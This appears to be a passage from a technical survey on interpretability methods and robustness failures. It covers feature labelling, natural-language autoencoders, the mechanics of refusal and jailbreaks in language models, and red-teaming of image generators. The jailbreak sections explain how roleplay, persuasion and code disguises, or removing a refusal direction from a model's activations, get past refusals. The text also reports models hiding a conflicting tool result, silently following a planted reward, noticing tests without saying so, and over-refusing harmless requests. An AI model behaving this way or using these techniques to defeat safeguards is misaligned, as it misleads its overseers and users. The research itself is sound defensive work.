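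The second step can produce an inaccurate label if the explainer receives only the passages that activate the feature most strongly. For Cammarata's Titanic neuron, the explainer would probably write "the Titanic" and miss the neuron's weaker responses to related subjects. Kim and colleagues avoided this by dividing each feature's range of activation strengths into four parts and taking five passages from each.

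A high score does not prove that a label is right either. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) recall that the OpenAI researchers who automated the procedure in 2023 warned that the score cannot distinguish what a feature responds to from something correlated with it. Suppose a feature responds to capital letters, and a bank's angriest customers type in capitals. The label "complaints" could score well on typed messages but fail on dictated ones, which wouldn't be in capitals.

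Grading labels one at a time can also miss faults that involve two features. One expert who worked with Kim and colleagues found a feature that fires on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Both labels fit their features, but an engineer who used the first feature to detect words starting with "sta" would miss "state".

Finally, the explainer and the scorer are both language models, so they may share the same blind spots. To check, Kim and colleagues added human judgements. They collected labels from three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and used Llama as the scorer. Three interpretability experts each spent about two hours judging features by hand, and a classifier extended each expert's judgements to the rest of the 16,384 features. By these judgements, 45% to 51% of the features were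 "well explained" and 43% to 46% were "noisy". The passages for a noisy feature have no common pattern, so a better explainer would not help.

Automatic scores missed most of this noise. One researcher labelled a reference set of 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. A rule based on scores alone classed 58% of the noisy features in this set as well explained. The rule was lenient, since it accepted labels with an average score of 0.35 when guessing would score about 0.5. A stricter cut-off would probably have rejected more of the noise, along with some good labels.

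The experts' percentages are also rough. Each expert gave a final category to only 85 to 106 features by hand, and the classifier extended these judgements to other features. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference set, the experts' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contains many ambiguous features, so the classifier may have done better on other features. The study covers one autoencoder at one layer, but it gives developers good reason to read the passages behind a label before acting on it.

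### Activation oracles

With an activation oracle, a researcher can skip the labels and ask about an activation directly, for example whether the model has recognised that it is being tested. The oracle is a language model that accepts an activation where it would normally receive a token's list of numbers. To train it, researchers control the prompt so that they know the answers to questions about the resulting activations. They might instruct a chatbot to talk about paradoxes in quantum mechanics, save an activation from the conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about the chatbot's topic.

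This restricts the training to properties that researchers can set up in advance. The oracle can also use the question to guess the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on one narrow dataset, simple rewordings of the questions shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also invented explanations. When asked why a model had given a particular answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

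### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without a question, so its users do not need to suspect anything specific. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work mainly at Anthropic, built it from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training works as follows:

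1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
2. The verbalizer receives a new activation *h* and writes four or five short passages about it.
3. The reconstructor reads only those passages and produces its own version of the activation, $\hat{h}$.
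4. The reconstructor's weights change to bring $\hat{h}$ closer to *h*. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a close match, with a penalty for drifting too far from the style it learned in the first step.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

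Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code in which odd word choices carry the information. In tests for such a code, paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

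But the descriptions contain many false statements. One for a couplet about a rabbit quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. Statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. These checks cover only claims about the prompt, because nobody has known correct answers against which to check claims about what the model was computing.

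Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text is sufficient to identify the activation. A note that reads "the man in the red hat" may be enough to pick someone out at a station without explaining why he is there. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide some evidence for this view. They trained these autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tested whether the descriptions revealed useful facts, such as the period in which a book was written or the technique used to answer a maths problem. Both scores rose over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning and later declined, while reconstruction kept improving.

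One of their tests bears directly on robustness. The researchers gave the model 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model answered the last question incorrectly, they repeated it without the square to find out whether the square had caused the error. A judge then tried to infer this from the description of a single activation. The judge's results did not improve with training beyond the first 100 rounds, or with activations from more layers.

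Bazzani and Mossing also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several activation-based methods, including natural-language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. A tester who wants to know whether rewording matters should therefore reword the prompt and run it. Natural-language autoencoders are more useful for suggesting why a known failure happened. They also take too much compute to run everywhere, since describing each activation takes about 500 tokens.

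### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The failure was obvious from the replies, but its cause was not. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the first plausible hint of Russian in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different reply language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

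The pattern suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" language from faint cues. The researchers suspected that this came from training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply, and they later found such examples in the data. This finding strongly supports the explanation because the descriptions led to something the researchers could check independently. The decisive test would be to train the model without those examples and see whether the foreign replies stop.

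### A tool result that the model ignored

In another test of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to compute a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Anyone who read only the reply would assume the tool had returned 491.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool, and then relied on its own result. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch rather than planned to mislead. An attribution graph supported the claim that the model used its own earlier result. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. The graph estimates causal effects from gradients,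 so it corroborates the claim by a second method but does not test it by direct intervention.

### Editing a description to change an answer

The same researchers did intervene in a simpler case. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but added to its standing instructions a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. When the line was absent, its replies were all odd.

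The descriptions referred to the reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at a single token. This produced more odd answers than a random change did, and every answer was still a number.

Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the activation to the choice, but they doubt that it reveals a belief, since the model might be representing an instruction. That distinction makes little difference to a developer who wants to know why the model disobeyed the user. A bigger limitation is that the failure was fragile and did not seem to recur when the researchers used the public version of the model.

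### Suspicions that the model did not state

Petri's researchers could measure awareness of testing only when the target model stated it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of unstated awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary chats. To check this measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, which raised the measure, and subtracted it, which lowered the measure. More realistic prompts also tended to lower it.

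According to Šekrst and Geld, an activation that encodes only how artificial a prompt looks would respond in the same way. Even if that is all the activation encodes, the model still distinguishes benchmark problems from real requests, so a developer has reason to doubt that good behaviour on the benchmark will carry over to real requests.

### One feature behind two failures

Sparse autoencoders have also helped to trace failures. After fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as incorrect medical advice, some models misbehave on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. OpenAI studied this problem in GPT-4o and found a "misaligned persona" feature by looking for the features that changed most between the model's original and fine-tuned versions.

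*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar comparison by describing the difference between the two versions' activations in words. The paper reports that this method detected emergent misalignment better than a black-box baseline, but less well than the best existing methods for comparing models.

The features that change most need not be the ones that cause the failure, and a developer may not have a good version of the model for comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore worked with bad and good replies from the same model to the same prompt. They estimated how much each feature had contributed to a reply with

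$$\delta=-(g\cdot d)\,\big((a-\bar{a})\cdot d\big)$$

Here *d* is the feature's direction, *a* is the activation at one token of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the model's error in predicting that reply. If a step of 1 along *d* would lower the error by 0.5, and the activation is 2 further along *d* than average, the feature scores 1.0. A feature at its average level scores zero, however strongly it could affect the reply. The researchers subtracted each feature's score for the good reply from its score for the bad reply, averaged the differences over tokens and prompts, and kept the 100 highest-scoring features.

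They applied the method to a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of replies, and to one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, using 148 pairs. The same feature ranked first in both cases. To test it, they added its direction to the activations of models without these problems. Misaligned replies increased by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, more than with any other feature they tried. In the faulty models, suppressing individual features from the top 100 could also reduce the bad behaviour. These interventions are much better evidence of a cause than the scores alone, although another language model, GPT-5, did the grading.

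The feature's label also depends heavily on the evidence used to write it. GPT-5 described the passages that most strongly activated the feature as political argument and emotional public commentary. The logit lens gave tokens such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and adding the feature produced provocative, aggressive replies. A developer with only GPT-5's description would have had little reason to connect the feature with bad health advice.

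## What the internals show when refusals fail on reworded requests

A model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request may comply when someone sets the same request in a story, argues for it persuasively or disguises it as code. Researchers call a prompt that gets round a refusal a jailbreak. It exposes a robustness failure because the request is no less harmful in its new framing, so the answer should not change. Refusals are convenient to study because they are easy to recognise and researchers can collect hundreds of harmful and harmless requests. Jailbreaking is one of the few failures that researchers have traced to causes inside the model and tried to repair.

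### Finding a direction and testing it

The best-known diagnosis comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and saved the activations at the tokens that the chat software adds between the user's message and the reply. Let *H* be the harmful instructions, *B* the harmless ones, and *x(t)* the activation on instruction *t* at one layer and token. The difference of means is

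$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H}x(t)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B}x(t)$$

Suppose the harmful activations are (3, 1) and (5, 5), with a mean of (4, 3), and the harmless ones are (2, 0) and (0, −2), with a mean of (1, −1). Then *r* is (3, 4).

So far this is only a correlation. To test for a cause, the researchers changed the activations in two ways. They added *r* to the activations on harmless instructions, which is known as steering, and they removed the component along *r* from the activations on harmful ones:

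$$x'=x+r\qquad\text{and}\qquad x'=x-(\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r$$

Here $\hat r$ is *r* scaled to length 1, which is (0.6, 0.8) in the example. Steering moves (2, 0) to (5, 4), which is among the harmful activations. Removal turns (5, 5) into (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *r*.

If the direction matters for refusal, adding it should make a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model comply with harmful ones. The researchers calculated *r* for every layer and token position, then used separate instructions to choose the version that did best on both tests with the fewest side effects. The chosen direction had both effects on new instructions. With it added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, MMLU accuracy changed by at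 most 1.4 percentage points, though accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

Arditi and colleagues also tested one jailbreak on the smallest model, using a string of characters found by automated search. The string reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while a random string of the same length did not. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. This could explain why the jailbreak works, but the evidence comes from one string and one model. The researchers also warn that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Their two sets of instructions can't distinguish these possibilities, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and hardly any of the harmless ones.

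### Registering harm without refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates harm from refusal by examining harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. In the three open models tested, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, activations at the last token of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token before the reply, they grouped mainly by whether the model was about to refuse.

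A difference of means at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. On Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either one can make a model refuse a harmless request. To tell them apart, the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction switched Qwen2's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly", even on harmless requests. The refusal direction therefore seems to affect how the reply is worded more than how the model classifies the request.

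Jailbreaks can interfere with either the harmfulness signal or the refusal signal. Persuasive rewriting sometimes made a harmful request register as harmless. Other attacks mainly suppressed the refusal signal, and in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high while the model complied.

Zhao and colleagues used that leftover signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which checks whether a request's activations are closer to the average for harmful requests or for harmless ones. It detected 75.0% of persuasive requests that had got past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to screen prompts. On jailbreaks that insert the request into a ready-made template, Latent Guard detected only 53.5%, while Llama Guard 3 detected 91.4%. Latent Guard needs no second model, so a deployer with white-box access could run it alongside a conventional filter with little extra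 compute.

### Where roleplay weakens the signal

A roleplay jailbreak states the harmful request openly within a fictional framing. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same topic and form, and placed both in four such framings. Across four open models, refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without the framings and from 0% to 10.4% with them. For three of the models, the plain version had a short standing instruction that the roleplay version lacked, so roleplay may not explain the whole drop.

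The researchers then measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests survived the framing. Let *r* be the difference of means without roleplay and δ the difference with it. The score is

$$\rho=\frac{\delta\cdot r}{r\cdot r}$$

which is 1 if the signal keeps its full strength along the original direction and 0 if nothing is left. When roleplay had reversed a refusal, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the reply. When the model still refused, the second score was 0.26 to 0.30. Most of the harm signal was still there at the request, but little of it reached the place where the reply begins.

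Editing the activations at that place confirmed that they are a cause of the failed refusals. On new requests, reversing the average effect of the fictional scenario cut harmful compliance by 54.5 percentage points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma. But the same kind of edit raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so it isn't a usable repair.

A narrower intervention in Llama replaced the outputs of three attention heads with their outputs from a prompt without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, while doing the same with random groups of heads had no comparable effect. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that these heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it, but the results varied with the wording of the instructions, so they established where the scenario acts but not what the heads respond to. They also found that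 parts of a framing with little effect alone could have a large effect in combination, so a red team that tests one element at a time will underestimate the risk.

### A refusal that came one sentence late

In the same project as the Karpathy example, Anthropic's researchers examined a different kind of failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt asked how to make a bomb but disguised the word "bomb". The model spelled out the word, started to explain, and refused only in its second sentence.

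The attribution graph suggested why. Several features each supplied a piece of the word, but the model did not combine the pieces into the idea of a bomb before writing the word. Features representing bomb-making became strongly active only after the model wrote the phrase in its reply. These then activated features for harmful requests, and the start of a new sentence gave the model a chance to refuse.

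To check this, the researchers activated one of the bomb-making features earlier, just after the model had written the disguised word. This could make the model refuse immediately, whereas activating features for the word in general never raised the chance of a refusal above 6%. When the researchers suppressed the "new sentence" features, the model mostly refused outright if they held attention fixed, but kept complying if they let attention change. Part of the mechanism must therefore run through attention, which the graph leaves out.

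A follow-up by Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, shows how a graph can suggest a black-box test. They studied another disguised version of the request, which the model refused from the start. They expected the same cause, but the graph had no features specific to making a bomb, and the word "make" had little weight in it. This suggested that the verb did not matter, so they changed "make" to "detect". The model refused this harmless question too, as if the user had asked how to build a bomb. Chen and Lindsey present the work as preliminary, and they could not find the root of the refusal because the path ended in error nodes. Still, the graph led them to an unnecessary refusal that anyone with black-box access could confirm.

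### Training both signals to respond

A model that registers harm without refusing might be repaired by training its harmfulness and refusal signals to appear together. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, first measured both signals under three kinds of jailbreak. Persona prompts suppressed only the refusal signal, rewritten requests suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and code-based disguises suppressed both. Oddly, the rewritten requests succeeded even though the refusal signal was active, so that signal is not always enough to produce a refusal. For the persona and rewritten prompts, both signals were strong again while the model was writing its harmful reply, too late to stop it.

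HARC fine-tunes a small set of added weights. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the end of the request, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the equivalent for the refusal direction just before the reply. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

$$\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

where *m* is a target level. If *m* were 0.5, a prompt with similarities of 0.6 and 0.1 would incur a penalty of 0.4, all of it for the weak refusal signal. Harmless prompts incur a penalty when either similarity is above zero. Similar penalties apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, to catch harm that registers late. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and discourage changes to its replies to harmless prompts.

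The table shows the average success rate of four kinds of attack, and the share of requests refused on a test of harmless prompts that look risky. RepBend is an earlier method that also reshapes activations.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks that succeed | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless requests refused | Qwen-2.5-7B: attacks that succeed | Qwen-2.5-7B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
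| Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

RepBend stopped more attacks, but mostly by refusing everything. HARC's average score on five capability tests was slightly above the original's for both models, although Qwen's instruction-following score fell from 53.6% to 51.0%. Ordinary refusal training used the same prompts as HARC but had no term to protect replies to harmless prompts, so comparing the two does not show how much of the improvement comes from the coupling.

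HARC remained weak against code-based disguises, reducing their success rate only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. This fits the diagnosis, since those prompts barely activate either direction and give the training little to amplify. Chua and colleagues also found that someone with access to the weights can undo HARC with a modest amount of harmful fine-tuning, and they did not test attacks designed to defeat it.

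### Training without the refusal direction

DeepRefusal, described in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), takes the opposite approach by training the model to refuse without its usual refusal signal. It calculates the refusal direction once, then removes it at random during fine-tuning. It selects each layer with probability *p*, then each token within a selected layer with the same probability, so at *p* = 0.5 about a quarter of the activations lose the direction on each pass. The method also trains the model to refuse after the first words of a harmful reply.

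On Llama 3 8B, DeepRefusal reduced the success rate of code-based attacks from 87.1% to 0.2%, and of attacks that supply the start of the reply from 86.8% to 0.4%. On Mistral 7B, it reduced the success rate of code-based attacks only from 86.5% to 73.5%. HARC was less effective against code-based attacks than DeepRefusal was on Llama, but the two papers used different versions of the model and different tests, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.

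Choosing *p* involves a trade-off, shown here for Llama 3 8B. The middle column gives the success rate of an attacker who can access the model's internals and remove its refusal direction.

| Removal probability *p* | Attacks that remove the direction | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

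Even at the recommended setting of 0.5, the model refuses more than a quarter of the harmless requests in a test designed to provoke such mistakes. The training data included other examples from the same two test collections, so the model might refuse unfamiliar kinds of harmless requests more often. Scores also fell from 75.4% to 72.4% on school arithmetic and from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10 on conversation quality. A bank's customers would notice these problems every day, even though they might never see a jailbreak.

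### One direction or several

Both repairs depend on which directions researchers choose, and how many matter is still disputed. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) supports a shared mechanism, because a direction taken from one class of jailbreak made other classes less effective. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, with typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs almost at right angles. Even so, steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between proper and unnecessary refusals. A possible explanation, suggested by sparse autoencoders, is that a core of shared features produces the refusal and features specific to each category shape its style.

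Results from Xie and colleagues also suggest that there is more than one refusal direction. On the original Llama 3, removing the usual refusal direction gave attackers a 92.5% success rate, and an attack based on refusal directions at right angles to one another reached 90.6%.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) argues that no single direction captures the decision to refuse. Under an attack that supplies the start of the reply, the best difference-of-means direction separated refusals from compliance with an AUROC of 0.727, while a full linear probe reached 0.85. The gap is uncertain because there were only 70 cases. A linear probe also uses a single direction, so its higher score may just mean that the difference of means is a poor choice of direction. The steering result is better evidence for the claim. Adding the best-scoring difference-of-means direction restored no refusals,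 so a direction can help predict a refusal without controlling it.

### Larger and closed models

Among open models, size has not been an obvious barrier to these methods. The single direction worked in models of up to 72 billion weights. On Llama-3.1-70B, HARC cut the success rate of code-based attacks from 68.8% to 24.2%, and the other three kinds of attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. The more detailed findings, on individual attention heads, come from only two small models, with 1.8 billion and 8 billion weights.

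There is less evidence on commercial models because outsiders can't read or change their activations. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found several dozen features that regularly influenced refusals and fell into loose groups, which suggests that the mechanism is more complicated than a single direction. Arditi and colleagues caution that their result may not extend to larger proprietary models. Those models' developers could check, since a first estimate of the direction needs only a few hundred prompts.

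## Finding weaknesses in image generators

An image generator asked for a cat and a frog may produce a picture of only a cat. The picture can be sharp and well composed, with no sign that anything is missing. Language models also leave things out, but most image generators work differently, so engineers have to look for the cause in different places.

### From noise to picture

Most text-to-image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and have a network predict the noise from the result and the caption. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, describe how Stable Diffusion, an open family of such models, then makes a new picture:

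1. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers.
2. The software fills a grid with random numbers, the starting noise. The grid is a compressed form of a picture.
3. A network called the denoiser predicts the noise in the grid, and the software removes some of it. This step repeats, typically 50 times.
4. A decoder turns the finished grid into a picture.

To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, the software runs the denoiser twice at each step, once with the prompt *c* and once with an empty prompt ∅. If $z_t$ is the grid at step *t* and ε is the predicted noise, the software uses

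$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

where *s* is the guidance scale, often 7.5. If the two predictions for one number are 0.20 without the prompt and 0.22 with it, the software uses 0.35. A small effect of the prompt becomes a large one.

A language model writes one token at a time, so an engineer can look for the point where a reply went wrong. A diffusion model works on the whole picture at every step, and the early steps settle the layout. If that layout leaves out an object in the prompt, later steps will probably not add it. The same prompt can also succeed with one grid of starting noise and fail with another.

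A generator may drop objects, attach a colour to the wrong object, copy a picture from its training data, or produce a very different image after a small edit to the prompt. Newer systems still make noticeable mistakes. On 48 prompts, *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) counted 16 cases of garbled text and 9 wrong object counts from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, and 24 missing steps from Ideogram 3.0. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that models often skip parts of complicated instructions and sometimes nearly duplicate a reference picture.

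### Attention maps and the missing frog

In Stable Diffusion, words reach the picture through cross-attention, in which each patch of the picture draws on the tokens of the prompt. The denoiser computes a list of numbers $q_i$ for each patch and $k_j$ for each token. The share of patch *i*'s attention that goes to token *j* is

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

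where *d* is the length of each list. This is the softmax formula again, applied to words instead of candidate tokens. One token's shares across all patches form a map, which serves as attribution because it indicates where that word had the most influence. The denoiser computes many such maps, and *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025) describes the usual practice of averaging them.

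Suppose *d* is 4 and a picture has two patches, with only "cat" and "frog" competing for them.

| Patch | $q\cdot k$ for "cat" | $q\cdot k$ for "frog" | Share for "cat" | Share for "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Right | 4 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The shares in each patch add up to 1, but a word may not have the largest share in any patch. "Frog" comes second in both patches, so the generator may draw only the cat.

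The frog's map still has a brightest patch, on the right, which a person could easily mistake for the frog's location. Chefer and colleagues found this problem in a real picture, where the cat's map matched the cat but the frog's map highlighted irrelevant areas because there was no frog. A bright patch can also come from a shape that merely resembles part of an animal. A dim map doesn't prove that the model ignored a word. In "a blue cat", the text encoder has already passed information from "blue" to "cat", so the colour can reach the picture through "cat".

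Chefer and colleagues tested whether attention affects which objects appear by changing it during generation. They compared each object's highest attention share, picked the object with the lowest, and used the gradient to adjust the noisy grid so that this share rose. In the example, they would start with the frog's 0.38. They did this during the first half of the denoising steps, without retraining the model. When 65 people chose which of four methods' pictures best matched prompts naming two animals, they chose the corrected pictures 90.7% of the time and plain Stable Diffusion's 2.3% of the time. This is much better evidence than a map that attention affects which objects appear, although the study used only ten such prompts and adjusting the grid can change more than attention.

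Researchers disagree about why an object in the prompt goes missing from the image. *A-STAR* (2023) shows a case in which attention to a dog, a beach and an umbrella was strong at first but faded during denoising. *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (2024) compares the strength, spread and overlap of attention maps with how often objects appear, and attributes missing objects to overlap. *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (2024) points to the text encoder. Words that the encoder represents with similar lists of numbers tend to get overlapping maps, even when the grammar of the prompt keeps them apart, so a colour can end up on the wrong object. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and a correlation between maps and failures can't show which ones are.

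Other repairs also use attention. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2024) scores each attention head by its importance for a visual concept, checks the scores by weakening the heads in order of score, and uses them to reduce how often objects are left out of pictures. *Repairing Catastrophic-Neglect in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Attention-Guided Feature Enhancement* (2024) uses differences in attention to choose extra description for a neglected object. By human judgement, its rate of correct pictures was 10.1% to 16.3% higher than that of competing methods on three early versions of Stable Diffusion.

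Newer generators such as FLUX put words and image patches into one sequence, with a single attention step for both. *ConceptAttention* (2025) reports that in these models, attention's output vectors locate objects better than the attention weights do. A type of map that worked on Stable Diffusion may therefore not be the best one for newer generators.

### Predicting a bad picture early

In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) use attention maps to predict the quality of a picture before the generator finishes it. They trained a small network on maps from 15,000 prompts to predict the score the finished picture would get from ImageReward, a model that estimates human preferences. They tested the network on 5,000 other prompts from the same collection of captions. The table gives the network's AUROC for separating good pictures from bad ones, by the denoising step the maps came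 from.

| Generator | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

According to the abstract, the AUROC is above 0.9 across diverse models, but at this picture size only FLUX reached that level. The probe may also have succeeded partly by recognizing difficult prompts. In a stricter test, the probe was used to choose among ten grids of starting noise for the same prompt, which raised the average ImageReward score from 0.71 to 0.82 on SDXL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 on FLUX.

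The probe may be less useful for finding missing objects, because a beautiful picture of a cat could score well even if the prompt also asked for a frog. Cui and colleagues show a picture that lacks the requested building blocks and has a scattered map for those words, but their AUROC measures how well the probe predicts the score, not how well it predicts missing objects.

### Searching for prompts and noise that fail

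Automated red-teaming of image generators uses the same loop of proposing, running and scoring inputs as it does for language models, but the tester can vary the starting noise as well as the prompt. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, built an early system that does both. To find a failing prompt, it starts with "A photo of a cat" and proceeds as follows:

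1. A language model proposes words that could come next.
2. The system uses gradients to find a list of numbers for the next token that makes image classifiers less confident that the picture contains a cat.
3. It adds the proposed word whose numbers are closest to that list, then repeats the process up to ten times.

The search can succeed by fooling the classifiers even when the generator draws a cat correctly. Liu and colleagues therefore added a classifier that uses only outlines. In 40 runs, this raised the share of failures that people confirmed from 32.5% to 77.5%.

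A prompt search counted as successful if more than 10% of the pictures from its prompt were wrong. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, 59.8% of the searches succeeded by human judgement, compared with 6.4% for a simpler search. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually produced correct pictures, but when "fighting" replaced "and", 97% of the pictures had no cat.

The system also found starting noise that looked statistically normal but produced distorted pictures or left out the main object. For five weak categories, such as cats and cars in one model, even random noise produced irrelevant pictures 9.2% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50.5% with GLIDE, an older model. The prompt is therefore not always the cause of a failure. DeepFloyd, a generator with a larger language model as its text encoder, handled relationships between words better, which suggests that some failures start in the encoder,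 although the generators also differ in other ways.

*FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later system, needs only black-box access. It combined 758 objects with 437 attributes, such as colours and materials, leaving out implausible pairs. It tested each object alone, then with one attribute, then with two. For each combination, it generated 25 pictures and had a vision-language model identify the object and attributes from a list of options. A combination failed if fewer than 80% of the answers were right. After a failure, the system did not test longer versions of the same combination, so each recorded failure is as simple as possible.

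Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 247,430 of the 439,467 combinations tested. As with ProbeLLM, the search favours combinations that are likely to fail, so these totals don't measure how often users would see a failure. The results for single objects are easier to interpret because the system tested all 758 objects. Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 21.3% of them and SDXL Turbo on 12.0%.

The judge's errors may have inflated the number of failures. It agreed with people on 96% of objects but only about 85% of attributes. If it randomly misjudged correctly drawn attributes 15% of the time, it would mark as failures about one in six attributes that the generator had drawn correctly in all 25 pictures.

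Chen and colleagues also looked for the failing concepts in a sample of a million training examples. On average, concepts that failed were rarer, though the model also failed on fairly common ones such as "badminton". They did not retrain the model with more examples, so rarity is a plausible but unproven cause. They tested newer models only in case studies. In one, Flux.1-dev often failed to draw a grey camera but succeeded with other colours. Since each prompt contains only one main object, the search can't find errors like the missing frog.

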